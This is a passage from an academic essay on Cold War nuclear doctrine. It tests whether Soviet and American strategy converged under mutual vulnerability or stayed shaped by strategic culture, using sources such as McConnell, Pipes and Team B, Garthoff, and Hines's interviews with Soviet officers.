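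In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the American political scientist Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that military organisations seldom innovate on their own, because new methods disrupt their routines. A growing threat could make civilian leaders step in, often with help from dissenting officers, as when British ministers pushed for fighter defences in the late 1930s. If Posen is right, competition changes doctrine late and in jumps, so a long period without change does not prove that competitive pressure is absent.

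Colin Elman, in a dissertation at Columbia University, argued that a state's response to a rival's new practice depends on the threat and opportunity it presents, the quality of the information about it, and the likelihood and intensity of war. The Chinese study *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, on new elites and military imitation, summarises his conditions. In the nuclear case, they suggest that the Soviet Union was more likely to copy the United States than the reverse, because it had far more information to copy from. American strategists published their ideas and Congress debated weapons in public, while American analysts studying the Soviet Union had to rely on satellite photographs and a few stolen journals.

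Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeev's predecessor as chief of the General Staff, similarly pointed out that the United States had built the first atomic bomb, four years before the Soviet Union, and had tested the first hydrogen bomb. *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes this as an example of the Soviet leadership's new modesty about its weapons. Ogarkov had an obvious interest in presenting the Americans as the ones driving the arms race. His dates are right, but the Soviet Union could have been four years behind because it was imitating the United States or simply because it started later.

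### The same facts on both sides

The work of Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, points to a kind of convergence that does not depend on either side copying the other. In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* he largely defended the view that the United States needed only an assured ability to destroy Soviet cities after absorbing a first strike. Once both sides have that ability, he argued, military advantage can no longer bring decisive victory, because the losing side can still destroy the other's cities. Both sides face this retaliation whether or not their leaders believe a nuclear war can be won.

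Jervis developed the argument in two books of the 1980s, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. The essay *Variable MADness* treats them as the core of the "theory of the nuclear revolution" and traces part of the theory to Waltz. The theory describes a condition that is hard to escape by adding or removing weapons. During the build-up of the 1980s, an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center pointed out that each side could still destroy the other's society even if the United States completed its programme, or if both countries cut their arsenals in half.

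The main evidence for the theory is how the two governments behaved. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, observed that the major powers had not fought each other since 1945 and that severe crises between the superpowers were becoming about as rare as wars had once been. He was replying to John Mueller, who thought the memory of the Second World War and general contentment with the peace would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. Both explanations predict that the superpowers would be cautious, so their caution cannot settle the disagreement.

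Mutual vulnerability determines what would happen in an all-out war, but a government can still plan as if that vulnerability did not exist. Jervis called American strategy illogical because he thought Washington was doing this. He also gave beliefs an unusually large role in nuclear strategy because there is so little experience to correct them. His theory is therefore a better guide to how leaders would act in a crisis than to what plans their staffs would write.

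Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, a history of the nuclear competition of the 1970s, challenges the theory on this point. *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed* concludes from the book that American policymakers clearly believed nuclear weapons still had political and strategic uses, and that the changes in both arsenals during that decade reflected the competition. This is a strong objection to Jervis but not to Waltz's claim about competition. If competition drives convergence, both countries should keep looking for accurate missiles and ways to limit damage, whereas if mutual vulnerability drives it, both should settle for retaliation. Counting either result as "convergence" makes the test much too easy.

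### Emulation, common constraint and learning

Likeness between two doctrines can come about in at least three ways, each of which should leave different evidence.

Emulation is the deliberate copying of a rival's successful practice. The copier adopts the practice after the rival does, and the copier's files should contain evidence that it studied the original. The best sign of emulation is a borrowed detail that the copier did not need or would not have chosen. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, is a clear case, because its designers worked from stolen American plans. Two similar missile submarines are weaker evidence, since any navy that wants to hide missiles at sea will build something similar.

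A common constraint can produce similar doctrines without any copying. Each staff calculates for itself and finds, for instance, that no attack would destroy enough enemy missiles to prevent retaliation. If so, its papers should contain those calculations, and its views should change when the forces change, even if its officers have never met the other side's. Other countries in the same position should reach similar conclusions.

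Nuclear learning is a change of belief about nuclear weapons caused by experience, study or contact with the other side's experts. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found different degrees of it in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. He also argued that learning and "regimes", meaning agreed rules and practices, influence each other. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, since a treaty may reflect what two governments have already learned and then lead them to learn more.

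Emanuel Adler's article "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists around 1960, who won over their own government and whose ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and want governments to act on it. If the Soviets learned new concepts from Americans, those concepts should appear first among the Soviet scientists and officials who met Americans or studied their work, and only later among officers who did neither.

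These explanations are hard to separate by timing because the Soviet Union approached parity at the end of the 1960s and the two governments opened talks on strategic arms in November 1969. A change in Soviet thinking in 1972 could be a response to either. It would help to know who argued for the change and whether they based their case on Soviet calculations or American ideas.

### McConnell's interacting doctrines

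McConnell had made the most detailed case for convergence before his 1985 article, in *The Interacting Evolution of Soviet and American Military Doctrines* (1980), a paper for the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy. The paper dealt with strategic culture directly. McConnell suspected that people mostly applied the term to ideas whose practical origins they had forgotten, and his example was mutual assured destruction. It became a firm part of American policy only 15 to 20 years after the first atomic explosion in 1945, yet both its supporters and its critics treated it as an outlook that dated from that explosion. Truman and Eisenhower had relied on strategies for waging nuclear war, because the United States was so far ahead.

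He accepted that ideology governed the political side of Soviet doctrine, which covered the purposes of a war. But he argued that the military-technical side depended mainly on what the forces could do. Soviet theorists after Stalin held much the same view, that capitalist and socialist armies with similar equipment would fight in similar ways.

McConnell argues that a state that answers an attack in kind adds nothing to the damage the enemy's attack has already done to it, while a state that escalates invites further damage for the same stake. A state that can hold its own at every level therefore prefers to threaten a reply in kind, while a state that expects to lose at a lower level has to threaten escalation. The second state can hardly advertise the further damage without announcing its own suicide, so it has to promise victory.

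McConnell offers a different explanation for why American and Soviet doctrine sounded so unlike each other in the 1960s. By about 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had decided that the West could hold its own in a conventional war in Europe, so he could play down most nuclear options and reserve all-out war for retaliation. Khrushchev had let his conventional forces run down in favour of missiles, and Soviet writers therefore insisted that a war between the alliances would escalate and that their side would win. In the 1950s, when Washington thought itself weaker on the ground, its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had been the one talking of inevitable nuclear war. If McConnell is right, Soviet talk of victory, which others treated as prime evidence of a distinct culture, reflected the Soviet Union's military position.

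McConnell expected the differences to shrink as Soviet forces became more varied. By his dating, each five-year economic plan brought one new option. At the start of the 1960s the Soviet Union was ready only for all-out nuclear war. It added conventional intervention in the Third World around 1965-66, limited intercontinental strikes on military targets around 1970-71, and a nuclear war confined to Europe around 1975-76. In preparing for a war between the alliances, Soviet planners had started with the most destructive option and worked down, while the Americans had concentrated on conventional war and deterring an all-out attack. McConnell thought both might end up with the full range. Soviet writers of the 1970s also seemed readier to accept mutual assured destruction, but he warned against calling this ideological convergence and attributed it to "a logic of escalation and response that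 holds both East and West in thrall".

The argument contains a circularity much like the one Johnston found in the culture literature. McConnell used Soviet declaratory policy to infer how Soviet leaders saw the military balance, then used that perception to explain the policy. He recognised the problem and looked for outside evidence. Chinese writers had blamed Khrushchev for slowing the development of conventional weapons, and two later American defence secretaries judged that his forces had been poor. Khrushchev recalled refusing the army's requests for nuclear artillery and more accurate tactical missiles, which is the sort of civilian intervention Posen described. These sources make the conventional weakness credible, but they do not show that it was the reason for the doctrine.

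McConnell found better evidence in Soviet terms for combat tasks. According to one Soviet military author, "wiping out" a force meant destroying 80 to 90 per cent of it, "smashing" it 70 per cent, and "degrading" it only 10 to 15 per cent. From 1963, with few exceptions, Soviet writers spoke only of degrading American missiles, submarines and bombers at their bases, sometimes adding "significantly" or "to the maximum extent possible". This suggests that they did not expect to disarm the United States, which is what a common constraint should produce. The scale is less certain, because McConnell could check it against only one case, a Soviet admiral's remark that Japan had "significantly degraded" the Russian fleet in 1904 by sinking one battleship out of seven.

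McConnell's evidence for the limited options is much weaker because of how he read Soviet texts. He believed that Soviet authors disguised their own plans as descriptions of American ones. In 1976 General Rair Simonyan wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that the Pentagon had adopted a new classification of wars. McConnell knew of no such American classification, so he took the article as a coded announcement of Soviet thinking about a nuclear war limited to Europe. He also treated a change from "inevitable" to "possible" escalation as a sign of a new option. This method turns a Soviet article about American limited war into evidence that the Soviet Union plans the same thing, so an analyst who uses it will find similarities whether or not they exist.

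McConnell offered one check on his method. Soviet writers softened their language about escalation in local wars around 1966, and Soviet involvement in Third World conflicts followed, beginning with the Middle East war of 1967. This one success is useful, but it does not validate the method for nuclear options that nobody has used. He also believed that open publications were often the earliest sign of a new option. The two textbooks that Hines compared are evidence against this, because the formulas in the secret book of 1966 took 16 years to reach the open press. McConnell admitted that almost all American analysts thought Soviet declaratory policy on limited nuclear options had not changed. In his 1985 article, he still disputed the view that the Soviet Union had no such options, and no real conventional option beyond a two-week blitzkrieg that would turn nuclear if it failed.

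### Weapons, war plans, beliefs and negotiating positions

"Convergence" can refer to weapons, war plans, beliefs or negotiating positions. These often change independently, so evidence of convergence in one is poor evidence of convergence in the others.

By the end of the 1960s, both countries had similar nuclear-powered submarines carrying long-range missiles, but they planned to use them differently. The Americans valued theirs above all as a reserve that would survive a first strike. McConnell found no hint that Soviet planners meant to hold theirs back to deter attacks on Soviet cities during a war, and in 1966 a Soviet admiral had placed navies in the "first echelon" of the strategic strike forces.

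War plans can also resemble each other more than official statements do. In 1963 McNamara was moving towards assured destruction as the public standard for American forces. McConnell notes that McNamara privately told the Air Force to treat his earlier talk of counterforce as a guide to using its weapons, but not to buying more. Soviet target lists of the decade included both military and civilian targets. An analyst comparing McNamara's later speeches with Soviet manuals would have seen a sharper contrast than one comparing the two countries' war plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* argues more generally that mutual assured destruction was not the prime American nuclear doctrine and had for decades been only one idea among several.

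Leaders can come to share beliefs about nuclear war even when their arsenals are very unequal. In December 1953 Eisenhower spoke of the possible destruction of civilisation. Within months Georgii Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation, although the American stockpile was then many times larger than the Soviet one. His colleagues rejected the statement. McConnell argues that they did so because a country relying on preemption could not admit that a war would destroy it too. If so, Soviet leaders had reason to deny the belief in public whether or not they held it.

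In 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although their doctrines differed on how a nuclear war would go. American doctrine was moving towards flexible response, while Soviet doctrine was still that a war between the alliances would become all-out.

### A deadline and a set of predictions

Waltz described a tendency without saying how long it would take, so it cannot be proved wrong. If the two doctrines still differ, a defender can always say that the pressure needs more time. Taliaferro (*State building for future wars*, 2006) objected that states do not always copy the leading powers promptly or uniformly, and proposed adding a state's ability to extract resources from its society to the explanation. This may well improve the theory, but it also gives defenders another way to explain any delay.

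McConnell extended his pattern of five-year plans to suggest an independent option for battlefield nuclear war in 1981-85 and one for conventional war in 1986-90. He called this a mechanical projection and asked readers not to take it too seriously, but its dates make it easier to test than Waltz's tendency.

If the structural argument is right, it is reasonable to expect convergence by the mid-1980s. Both sides had secure retaliatory forces by the early 1970s, and a major weapon takes roughly ten years to go from approval to service. Beliefs and war plans should have changed sooner because they don't have to be manufactured. A separate explanation is that domestic industries decided what each country built, which could account for either similarities or differences between the arsenals.

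The culture argument also needs a precise definition. An American comparison from the end of the 1970s, published in Nautilus Institute's *The US and USSR Strategic Technologies and Nuclear War Fighting*, directly contrasted American deterrence with a Soviet doctrine of fighting, winning and surviving a nuclear war. But The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the low readiness of Soviet strike forces to a regime that put its own survival first, and low readiness fits poorly with a plan to strike first. A theory that can call either low readiness or a first-strike plan "cultural" predicts neither, so the table uses the version closest to Snyder and Gray, in which Soviet officers rely on destroying enemy weapons rather than on enemy restraint.

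The predictions in the convergence column assume mutual vulnerability and apply from the early 1970s. The prediction about arsenals also draws on Waltz's account of competition between states, which implies a continuing search for counterforce weapons.

| Subject | Strategic culture predicts | Structural convergence predicts | Evidence against culture | Evidence against convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
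| Victory | Soviet leaders and officers go on believing that they could win | Both sides privately conclude that neither could win | Soviet belief in victory fades as American retaliation becomes certain | Soviet planners still expect to win in the mid-1980s |
| First strikes | Soviet plans keep relying on preemption, more than American plans do | Both rely more on launch under attack or a second strike | Both sides' plans change in the same way | Only one side still relies mainly on preemption in the mid-1980s |
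| Limited war | Soviet planners reject small strikes as a means of bargaining | Both prepare such strikes once they have suitable weapons | Secret Soviet plans provide for restraint and bargaining | The Soviet Union has the weapons but no such plans by the mid-1980s |
| Arsenals | Differences last that geography, technology and industry cannot explain | Types, accuracy and protection of weapons grow more alike | Differences shrink, or have other causes | The forces grow less alike under parity |
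| Arms control | Soviet negotiators seek advantage and reject mutual vulnerability | Both accept limits that leave each able to retaliate | Soviet officials privately defend such limits as good for both sides | One side keeps trying to escape vulnerability through the treaties |

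## Did Soviet leaders think a nuclear war could be won?

In July 1977 the American magazine *Commentary* published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Pipes argued that Soviet leaders thought the country with better preparations and a better strategy "could win and emerge a viable society", and that they did not regard nuclear war as "mutual suicide" (quoted in Burr and Savranskaya).

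Some critics took Pipes to mean that Moscow was planning such a war. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, wrote in 1979 that Pipes had suggested this and had argued that Soviet leaders seemed confident of winning. Pipes replied in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that he had said neither. He argued that Soviet leaders did not want a war, because they hoped to reach their global aims without one, but prudently assumed that one might happen anyway. They expected strategic nuclear weapons to decide such a war, so they prepared, by offensive and defensive means, to come out of it with the smallest possible losses and their political system intact, which was what he meant by "victorious". He concluded that they had adopted a doctrine of fighting and winning, and rejected the prevailing American view that nuclear weapons existed to deter and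 had no rational use.

The first three premises would apply to almost any general staff with nuclear weapons, so the conclusion depends on the fourth, which is about what Soviet leaders prepared for. But a government can try to limit its losses and preserve its institutions without believing that it will succeed. Pipes's definition of victory also requires little, since a Soviet Union that had lost half its people would have "won" if the Party still governed the rest. The claim in the letter may well be true, but it is much weaker than the one in the article's title.

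Pipes drew part of his evidence from Soviet officers, who had written since the early 1960s that nuclear missiles could decide a war at once, where earlier wars had required a slow accumulation of tactical successes. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) argued that everything these officers published was official because censors controlled it. But the disclaimer that *Military Thought* printed for its top-secret articles suggests that the censors let officers disagree with each other. Pipes also cited the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who warned in 1975 that missiles with several separately aimed warheads would make a first strike advantageous. Sakharov wrote, however, that this would be so "for either side", so his point was about the weapons rather than Soviet beliefs.

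Pipes also drew on the weapons themselves as evidence. He thought the accurate, heavy missiles of the 1970s could only be meant to destroy the American deterrent in wartime. He took Soviet air defences, civil defence and the anti-missile system around Moscow as proof that the leadership rejected mutual assured destruction, since that doctrine required each country to stay exposed to the other's retaliation. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that Soviet leaders wanted superiority both to intimidate other countries and to fight effectively if war broke out. Later in the interview he came close to his opponents' view of Soviet leaders when he dismissed the idea that only treaties kept the superpowers from attacking each other, "because we know, on both sides, how destructive these weapons are".

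### Team B and the estimate of December 1976

Pipes had worked out much of this position while leading Team B, a group of outsiders whom the CIA invited in 1976 to challenge its analysis. The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and public figures who suspected that the agency was underrating the Soviet threat. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in June 1976 and set up three teams, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Pipes led the third, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B". He picked its members, who included Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator; Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; and a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

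The team started work in late August and had the same intelligence data as the CIA analysts. It complained mainly about "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that the other side wants a weapon for the same reasons one would want it oneself. Pipes blamed this habit on the influence of natural scientists, who in his view thought nuclear weapons had one rational use in any country, just as physics had one set of laws. Booth criticized ethnocentrism in a similar way three years later, but Pipes also claimed to know what the Soviet leaders believed. His team concluded that they saw nuclear weapons as tools of war whose proper use "promised victory". Hines quotes the team's report as saying that, in the Soviet view, "nuclear war could be fought and won".

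CIA analysts were meanwhile preparing National Intelligence Estimate 11-3/8-76, that year's edition of the American intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The agencies disagreed about what Soviet leaders expected. According to the main text, these leaders agreed on the need to ensure that their country survived a nuclear war, and Soviet doctrine held that such a war could be won. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force dissented because they found this too mild. They believed Soviet leaders thought they could acquire the ability to fight a nuclear war and survive it with enough resources to dominate the world afterwards. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the opposite direction. It would not describe Soviet aims as "war-winning" or even "war-survival", and thought Moscow was improving its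 forces mainly to avoid falling behind.

These positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The main text described what Soviet doctrine taught, the military agencies described an ability they thought Soviet leaders hoped to acquire, and the State Department declined to infer an aim from the weapons. None of the three claimed that Soviet leaders in 1976 expected to win a nuclear war.

Pipes and the CIA disagreed about how far Team B had changed the estimate. Pipes maintained that the agency drastically revised its draft after his team criticised it in November. Howard Stoertz, the official in charge of the estimate, wrote to *Commentary* that concern in the estimates had been growing for several years as Soviet weapons programmes continued, and that his staff had accepted some of the criticisms without adopting the team's views. Pipes answered that comparing the two drafts would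 prove him right, but both were still secret. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that Team B had made some valid points but that its membership was too one-sided. The committee did not try to judge whose account of the Soviet Union was correct, and one of its members, Malcolm Wallop, complained about this.

Stoertz also thought that Soviet behaviour since 1977 had cast doubt on the *Commentary* article. Pipes conceded that Soviet officers now boasted less about winning. He attributed this largely to the publicity about Team B, which had shown Moscow how much the boasts damaged its image, noting that Brezhnev had first called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the story broke. The timing gives this explanation some support, but if denials are treated as attempts to hide the belief in victory that boasts reveal, no public statement by a Soviet leader could have counted against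 the theory. Pipes could still cite the weapons as evidence, though they had other possible explanations.

### Garthoff's answer

Raymond Garthoff made the opposing case in his 1978 article "Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy". According to Hines's summary, Garthoff held that Soviet political and military leaders saw a strategic balance of mutual deterrence as basically stable and the best means of avoiding nuclear war, and that the political leadership had given up the aim of military superiority. He explained Soviet weapons programmes largely as responses to perceived threats, especially new American technology.

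He accepted that the Soviet military relied on counterforce weapons to make its deterrent credible, that it would fight if deterrence failed, and that it would then try to leave the Soviet Union less devastated than the United States. Pipes could have agreed with all of that. The two men differed over what Soviet leaders thought such efforts could achieve, and so over whether those leaders would ever regard nuclear war as an acceptable risk. Lambeth, writing in the same year, said Soviet doctrine reflected a belief that if deterrence failed "some recognizable form of victory is theoretically attainable", a phrase that fits both readings. A staff officer might need to believe this to do his job, while a member of the Politburo might regard it as no more than theory.

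Senior American officials of the 1970s tended towards this middle position, at least as they recalled it in 1991. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Hines that the Soviet civilian leaders had not believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. He thought the top officers had not really expected their country to survive one either, but had tried to improve its chances. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said the Soviets had not been preparing to start a war but had planned to win if one broke out. James Schlesinger, defence secretary under Nixon and Ford, had been unsure whether the Soviets believed their own "pep talk". These men spoke after the Soviet threat had largely disappeared, which may have made their earlier judgements sound calmer than they were.

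### What the Soviet studies found

Hines learned from interviews in Moscow that Soviet institutes had modelled a nuclear war and found that nobody would win it, and that their results had then disappeared. Neither Pipes nor Garthoff could have known this in the 1970s.

Iurii Mozzhorin ran TsNIIMash, the leading research institute of the Soviet missile industry. In June 1968 he presented its modelling of nuclear war to a scientific council of the Defence Ministry, with the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, present. The institute had found that the Soviet Union could not win whether it struck first or retaliated. The first-strike result matters more for the dispute, because Pipes argued that Soviet strategists saw a well-timed first blow as the route to victory. Mozzhorin was describing his own institute's work 25 years later, but Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General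 Staff, separately told Hines about major studies of its effects in 1968 and 1972.

The General Staff held three exercises in the early 1970s to examine the consequences of an American first strike. Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and Grechko attended the last, in 1972. According to Andrian Danilevich, who was also there, the briefers assumed that the United States had fired 70 per cent of its strategic weapons. They told the leaders that 80 million Soviet citizens would be dead, that 85 per cent of the country's industry would be gone, and that the armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose. The Soviet reply would do even more harm to the United States.

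The exercise also included three real missile launches with dummy warheads, and the organisers gave Brezhnev a button to press. Danilevich, who was standing beside Grechko, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. This account relies on one man's memory, and Brezhnev could have feared a nuclear war and still thought it winnable. The casualty figures are better evidence of what the leaders had learned. In the 1960s McNamara had defined assured destruction as the destruction of between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and between half and three-quarters of Soviet industry. The exercise's figure of 80 million people was about a third of the population in 1972. The General Staff's own calculations had shown that the United States could cause roughly the destruction McNamara said it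 could, though his standard applied to American retaliation and the exercise to an American first strike.

Danilevich wrote the summary of the 1972 study, but his superiors never issued it because they thought it would damage morale. In later studies, analysts lowered the predicted destruction by adding coefficients which assumed that some American warheads would fail to explode, others would miss, and fewer would burst at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. Danilevich said that until the early or mid-1980s, the adjusted results made it somewhat easier to contemplate fighting a nuclear war. In his chronology of Soviet strategy, Hines marks four sets of findings from between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s as suppressed, including Mozzhorin's.

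The suppression probably affected soldiers more than politicians. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise or ask seriously about nuclear strategy from 1972 until he left the General Staff in 1990. They left the planning to officers, many of whom then worked with less dire figures than the leaders had heard.

Even so, the officers did not plan for anything they could call a victory. Tsygichko told Hines that the General Staff never wrote a working definition of victory, because it understood how great the devastation would be. Planners calculated how much they could destroy in the enemy's country and hoped that some "pockets" of civilisation would survive in their own. Akhromeev said that in practical terms neither side would have won. Both men were speaking in retrospect and had reputations to protect. But Hines finds that the Voroshilov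 lectures show the same lack of confidence about winning, though they also show that the academy trained officers to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

### Evidence that officers believed in victory

Another of Danilevich's answers supports Pipes. In September 1992 Hines asked him whether the Soviet Union could have improved its chances of survival by gaining a nuclear advantage. Danilevich listed areas in which the General Staff had thought the Soviet Union was ahead, including the number of weapons, missile payload and silo protection. "So we thought that we could win a nuclear war", he said, by striking the Americans and then using Soviet superiority to finish it. He added that people accepted the possibility of survival until the beginning of the 1980s.

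Hines concluded that Soviet leaders had not expected any meaningful victory. His chapter on the outcome of nuclear war includes the remark about survival but leaves out the one about winning. Burr and Savranskaya go further and write that nobody in the leadership believed even survival was possible. Danilevich was not a political leader, and by "we" he probably meant the General Staff, so his answer does not directly refute them. But it deserves more weight than either account gives it. Hines relied on Danilevich more than on any other interviewee, and the answer appears in a transcript of a tape rather than in notes, so the words are likely to be his own.

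It's harder to say when the belief ended, because Danilevich gave different dates. In March 1990 he said that the Soviets had come to see nuclear use as futile by the mid-1970s. That December he said the General Staff had firmly concluded by 1981 that it would be catastrophic. In 1992 he said the belief in survival had ended at the start of the 1980s. Perhaps specialists reached the conclusion first and the institution followed. If so, Pipes was partly right about Soviet officers when he published his article, but his view of them was wrong within about five years.

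Soviet leaders continued to speak publicly of victory in a nuclear war after any private confidence in it had faded. Hines reports that Tsygichko called victory a "theoretical" concept and said the Soviet Union needed an official belief in it for ideological reasons. The Party taught that socialism would inevitably defeat capitalism, and it could hardly make an exception for nuclear war. McConnell instead traced talk of victory to Soviet reliance on preemption. On either explanation, leaders made these claims partly because their positions required it, so the claims are weak evidence of what they expected.

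The government also spent enormous sums on shelters and on reserves of food and other supplies, hoping that life could begin again after a nuclear exchange, even though scientists warned that fallout would kill any survivors. Tsygichko inferred that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances. Pipes saw civil defence as a rejection of mutual assured destruction. Hines thinks the shelters show pessimism, because leaders who were sure of destroying the American missiles first would have had less need to hide from them. He adds that Politburo members vainly hoped to save their own lives and power. The shelters show that the leaders had not resigned themselves to dying, but they show little about what the leaders expected to happen, since people take precautions even against disasters they cannot prevent.

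Danilevich attributed the collapse of belief in survival mainly to the weapons and only secondarily to Gorbachev. By then the Soviet Union had about 12,000 strategic warheads, the United States also had a large and varied force, and it had become clear that no first strike could prevent retaliation. He said that even if an attack destroyed most of the enemy's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would be enough to destroy a state. Soviet officers had also begun to consider the ecological effects. In the early 1980s, when Fidel Castro urged a harder line against the United States that might include nuclear strikes, Soviet experts explained to him what the fallout would do to Cuba, and he dropped the idea.

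This fits the convergence argument's prediction that both sides would privately give up on victory, though it happened about ten years later than mutual vulnerability alone would imply. A defender of the strategic culture argument could attribute the delay to the persistence of an old belief, and the refusal to accept the studies does look like an institution protecting what it taught. But if the belief had rested only on deep habit, nobody would have needed to suppress the calculations or adjust the models. The political leaders, who had heard the unadjusted figures, seem by 1972 to have lost whatever confidence in victory they had.

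### American plans for fighting a nuclear war

American planners faced the same difficulty that Mozzhorin's institute had modelled. From the early 1960s, their plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the targets of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. It included counterforce strikes, which are attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. These limit damage only if they arrive before the enemy has fired, and even a very successful attack may leave the enemy enough weapons for a devastating reply.

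The first version, SIOP-62, had 16 options, which mostly reflected how much warning there would be. Under the first option, only the forces on alert would be launched, while the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. Burr and Savranskaya report from the plan's official history that the military command required at least 75 per cent assurance that weapons would reach their targets, and that the planners provided 85 per cent on average, which meant using more weapons. The resulting radiation would have exceeded limits set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. SIOP-63, which shaped American planning until the mid-1970s, allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action and kept the option of preemption.

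American war plans therefore provided for fighting a nuclear war throughout the years when, according to Pipes, mutual assured destruction dominated American policy. Much of the contrast he found came from comparing Soviet military manuals with the theory that McNamara and many scientists defended in public.

In the 1970s American public policy moved closer to the country's war plans. Schlesinger introduced more selective options, and in the summer of 1980 Carter approved Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). Pentagon officials wanted to threaten what they thought Soviet leaders valued most. American intelligence listed this as their personal power, the structures of the Soviet state and control over Eastern Europe. The directive provided for selective attacks on all three, though the Politburo's members were far down the target list. Officials leaked its main points so that Moscow would know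 about them, which could help deter Soviet leaders but would not have helped a secret plan for winning a war.

Brzezinski described the same directive differently. He told Hines that it was meant to give the United States a war-fighting capability, and that Washington had professed to accept mutual assured destruction while moving away from it. He saw no contradiction between war-fighting and deterrence in Soviet policy either, because an enemy who can fight effectively is more frightening. But he thought Soviet planners had studied the military uses of nuclear weapons more systematically than Americans had, particularly for a war in Europe or Asia. This may be a real difference in emphasis, but it is much smaller than the one Pipes described in 1977.

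According to Pipes, Brzezinski's own studies had shown that Team B was right, and with PD-59 the United States was at last preparing its forces to impress the Soviet General Staff rather than American professors. If Pipes was right, a belief about Soviet doctrine helped make the two countries' stated policies more alike. But that belief cannot explain the origin of American counterforce planning, which began at least 15 years before Team B.

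Pipes opened his account with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. When someone asked him in 1982 whether the United States expected to emerge victorious from a nuclear war, he answered that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. He did not say whether he expected to prevail. In 1985 Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and should not be fought, and his government continued to buy counterforce weapons.

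Soviet analysts drew conclusions from American weapons much as Pipes did from Soviet ones. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos stood fairly close together and had relatively light protection. The Soviet high command reasoned that a country expecting to be attacked would have protected its missiles better, so the missiles must be meant for a first strike. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly everyone interviewed for the Pentagon study had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first.

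## Striking first, launching on warning, or waiting to retaliate

In the 1960s the Soviet General Staff relied on preemption, striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. By 1980, according to Danilevich, the Soviet Union had renounced preemption and kept only launch under attack and a second strike. Hines elsewhere puts the renunciation at about 1981, and some of his witnesses doubted that the General Staff had ever really given it up. Once Soviet missiles could survive an attack or leave the ground before one landed, the technical reasons for preemption were gone, and one would expect officers to have dropped it unless it rested on belief.

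### The lesson of June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Stalin had dismissed warnings of the attack, and the Germans destroyed much of his air force on its airfields. Many Soviet commanders of the 1960s had fought in that war, and they saw waiting to retaliate as a repetition of 1941. Grechko, defence minister from 1967 to 1976, reportedly said that he did not want to repeat the mistakes of 1941 by waiting to be struck on the head.

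That remark comes from Mozzhorin, who was on the other side of the argument. General Igor Illarionov, who also thought Grechko had no faith in retaliation, was an aide to one of Grechko's rivals, Dmitrii Ustinov, the Party secretary in charge of the defence industry. But Grechko's decisions support what both men said. He resisted spending money on stronger silos, and when the science committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces endorsed a mobile missile, which an enemy would have trouble finding, he disbanded the committee. Illarionov also blamed him for cancelling a mobile missile in 1968, but this is weaker evidence because a rocket forces general told Hines that the missile had blown up in a test that year.

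The memory of 1941 explains why Soviet officers disliked the idea of a second strike, but not why they should have preferred preemption to launch under attack. Its plainest lesson is never to be caught unprepared, and a country can follow that lesson by building better radars and launching its missiles while the enemy's are still in the air. Americans also had a surprise attack to remember, at Pearl Harbor that December.

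### Thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union. To launch under attack, a country has to detect the attack, decide what to do and get its own missiles out of their silos within that time:

warning time + decision time + launch time < flight time (about 30 minutes)

Danilevich said that in the 1960s crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two to three to mate its warhead. The total was seven to nine hours, while American missiles had a flight time of 30 minutes. Crews could keep a missile fuelled, but in the first generation of silos they had to drain and refurbish it after two days. The earliest missiles still took 20 to 30 minutes to launch after the order arrived, presumably when already fuelled and armed. If launch took 20 minutes and warning took three, the leaders would have had seven minutes to decide,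 and if launch took 30 minutes they would have had no time at all.

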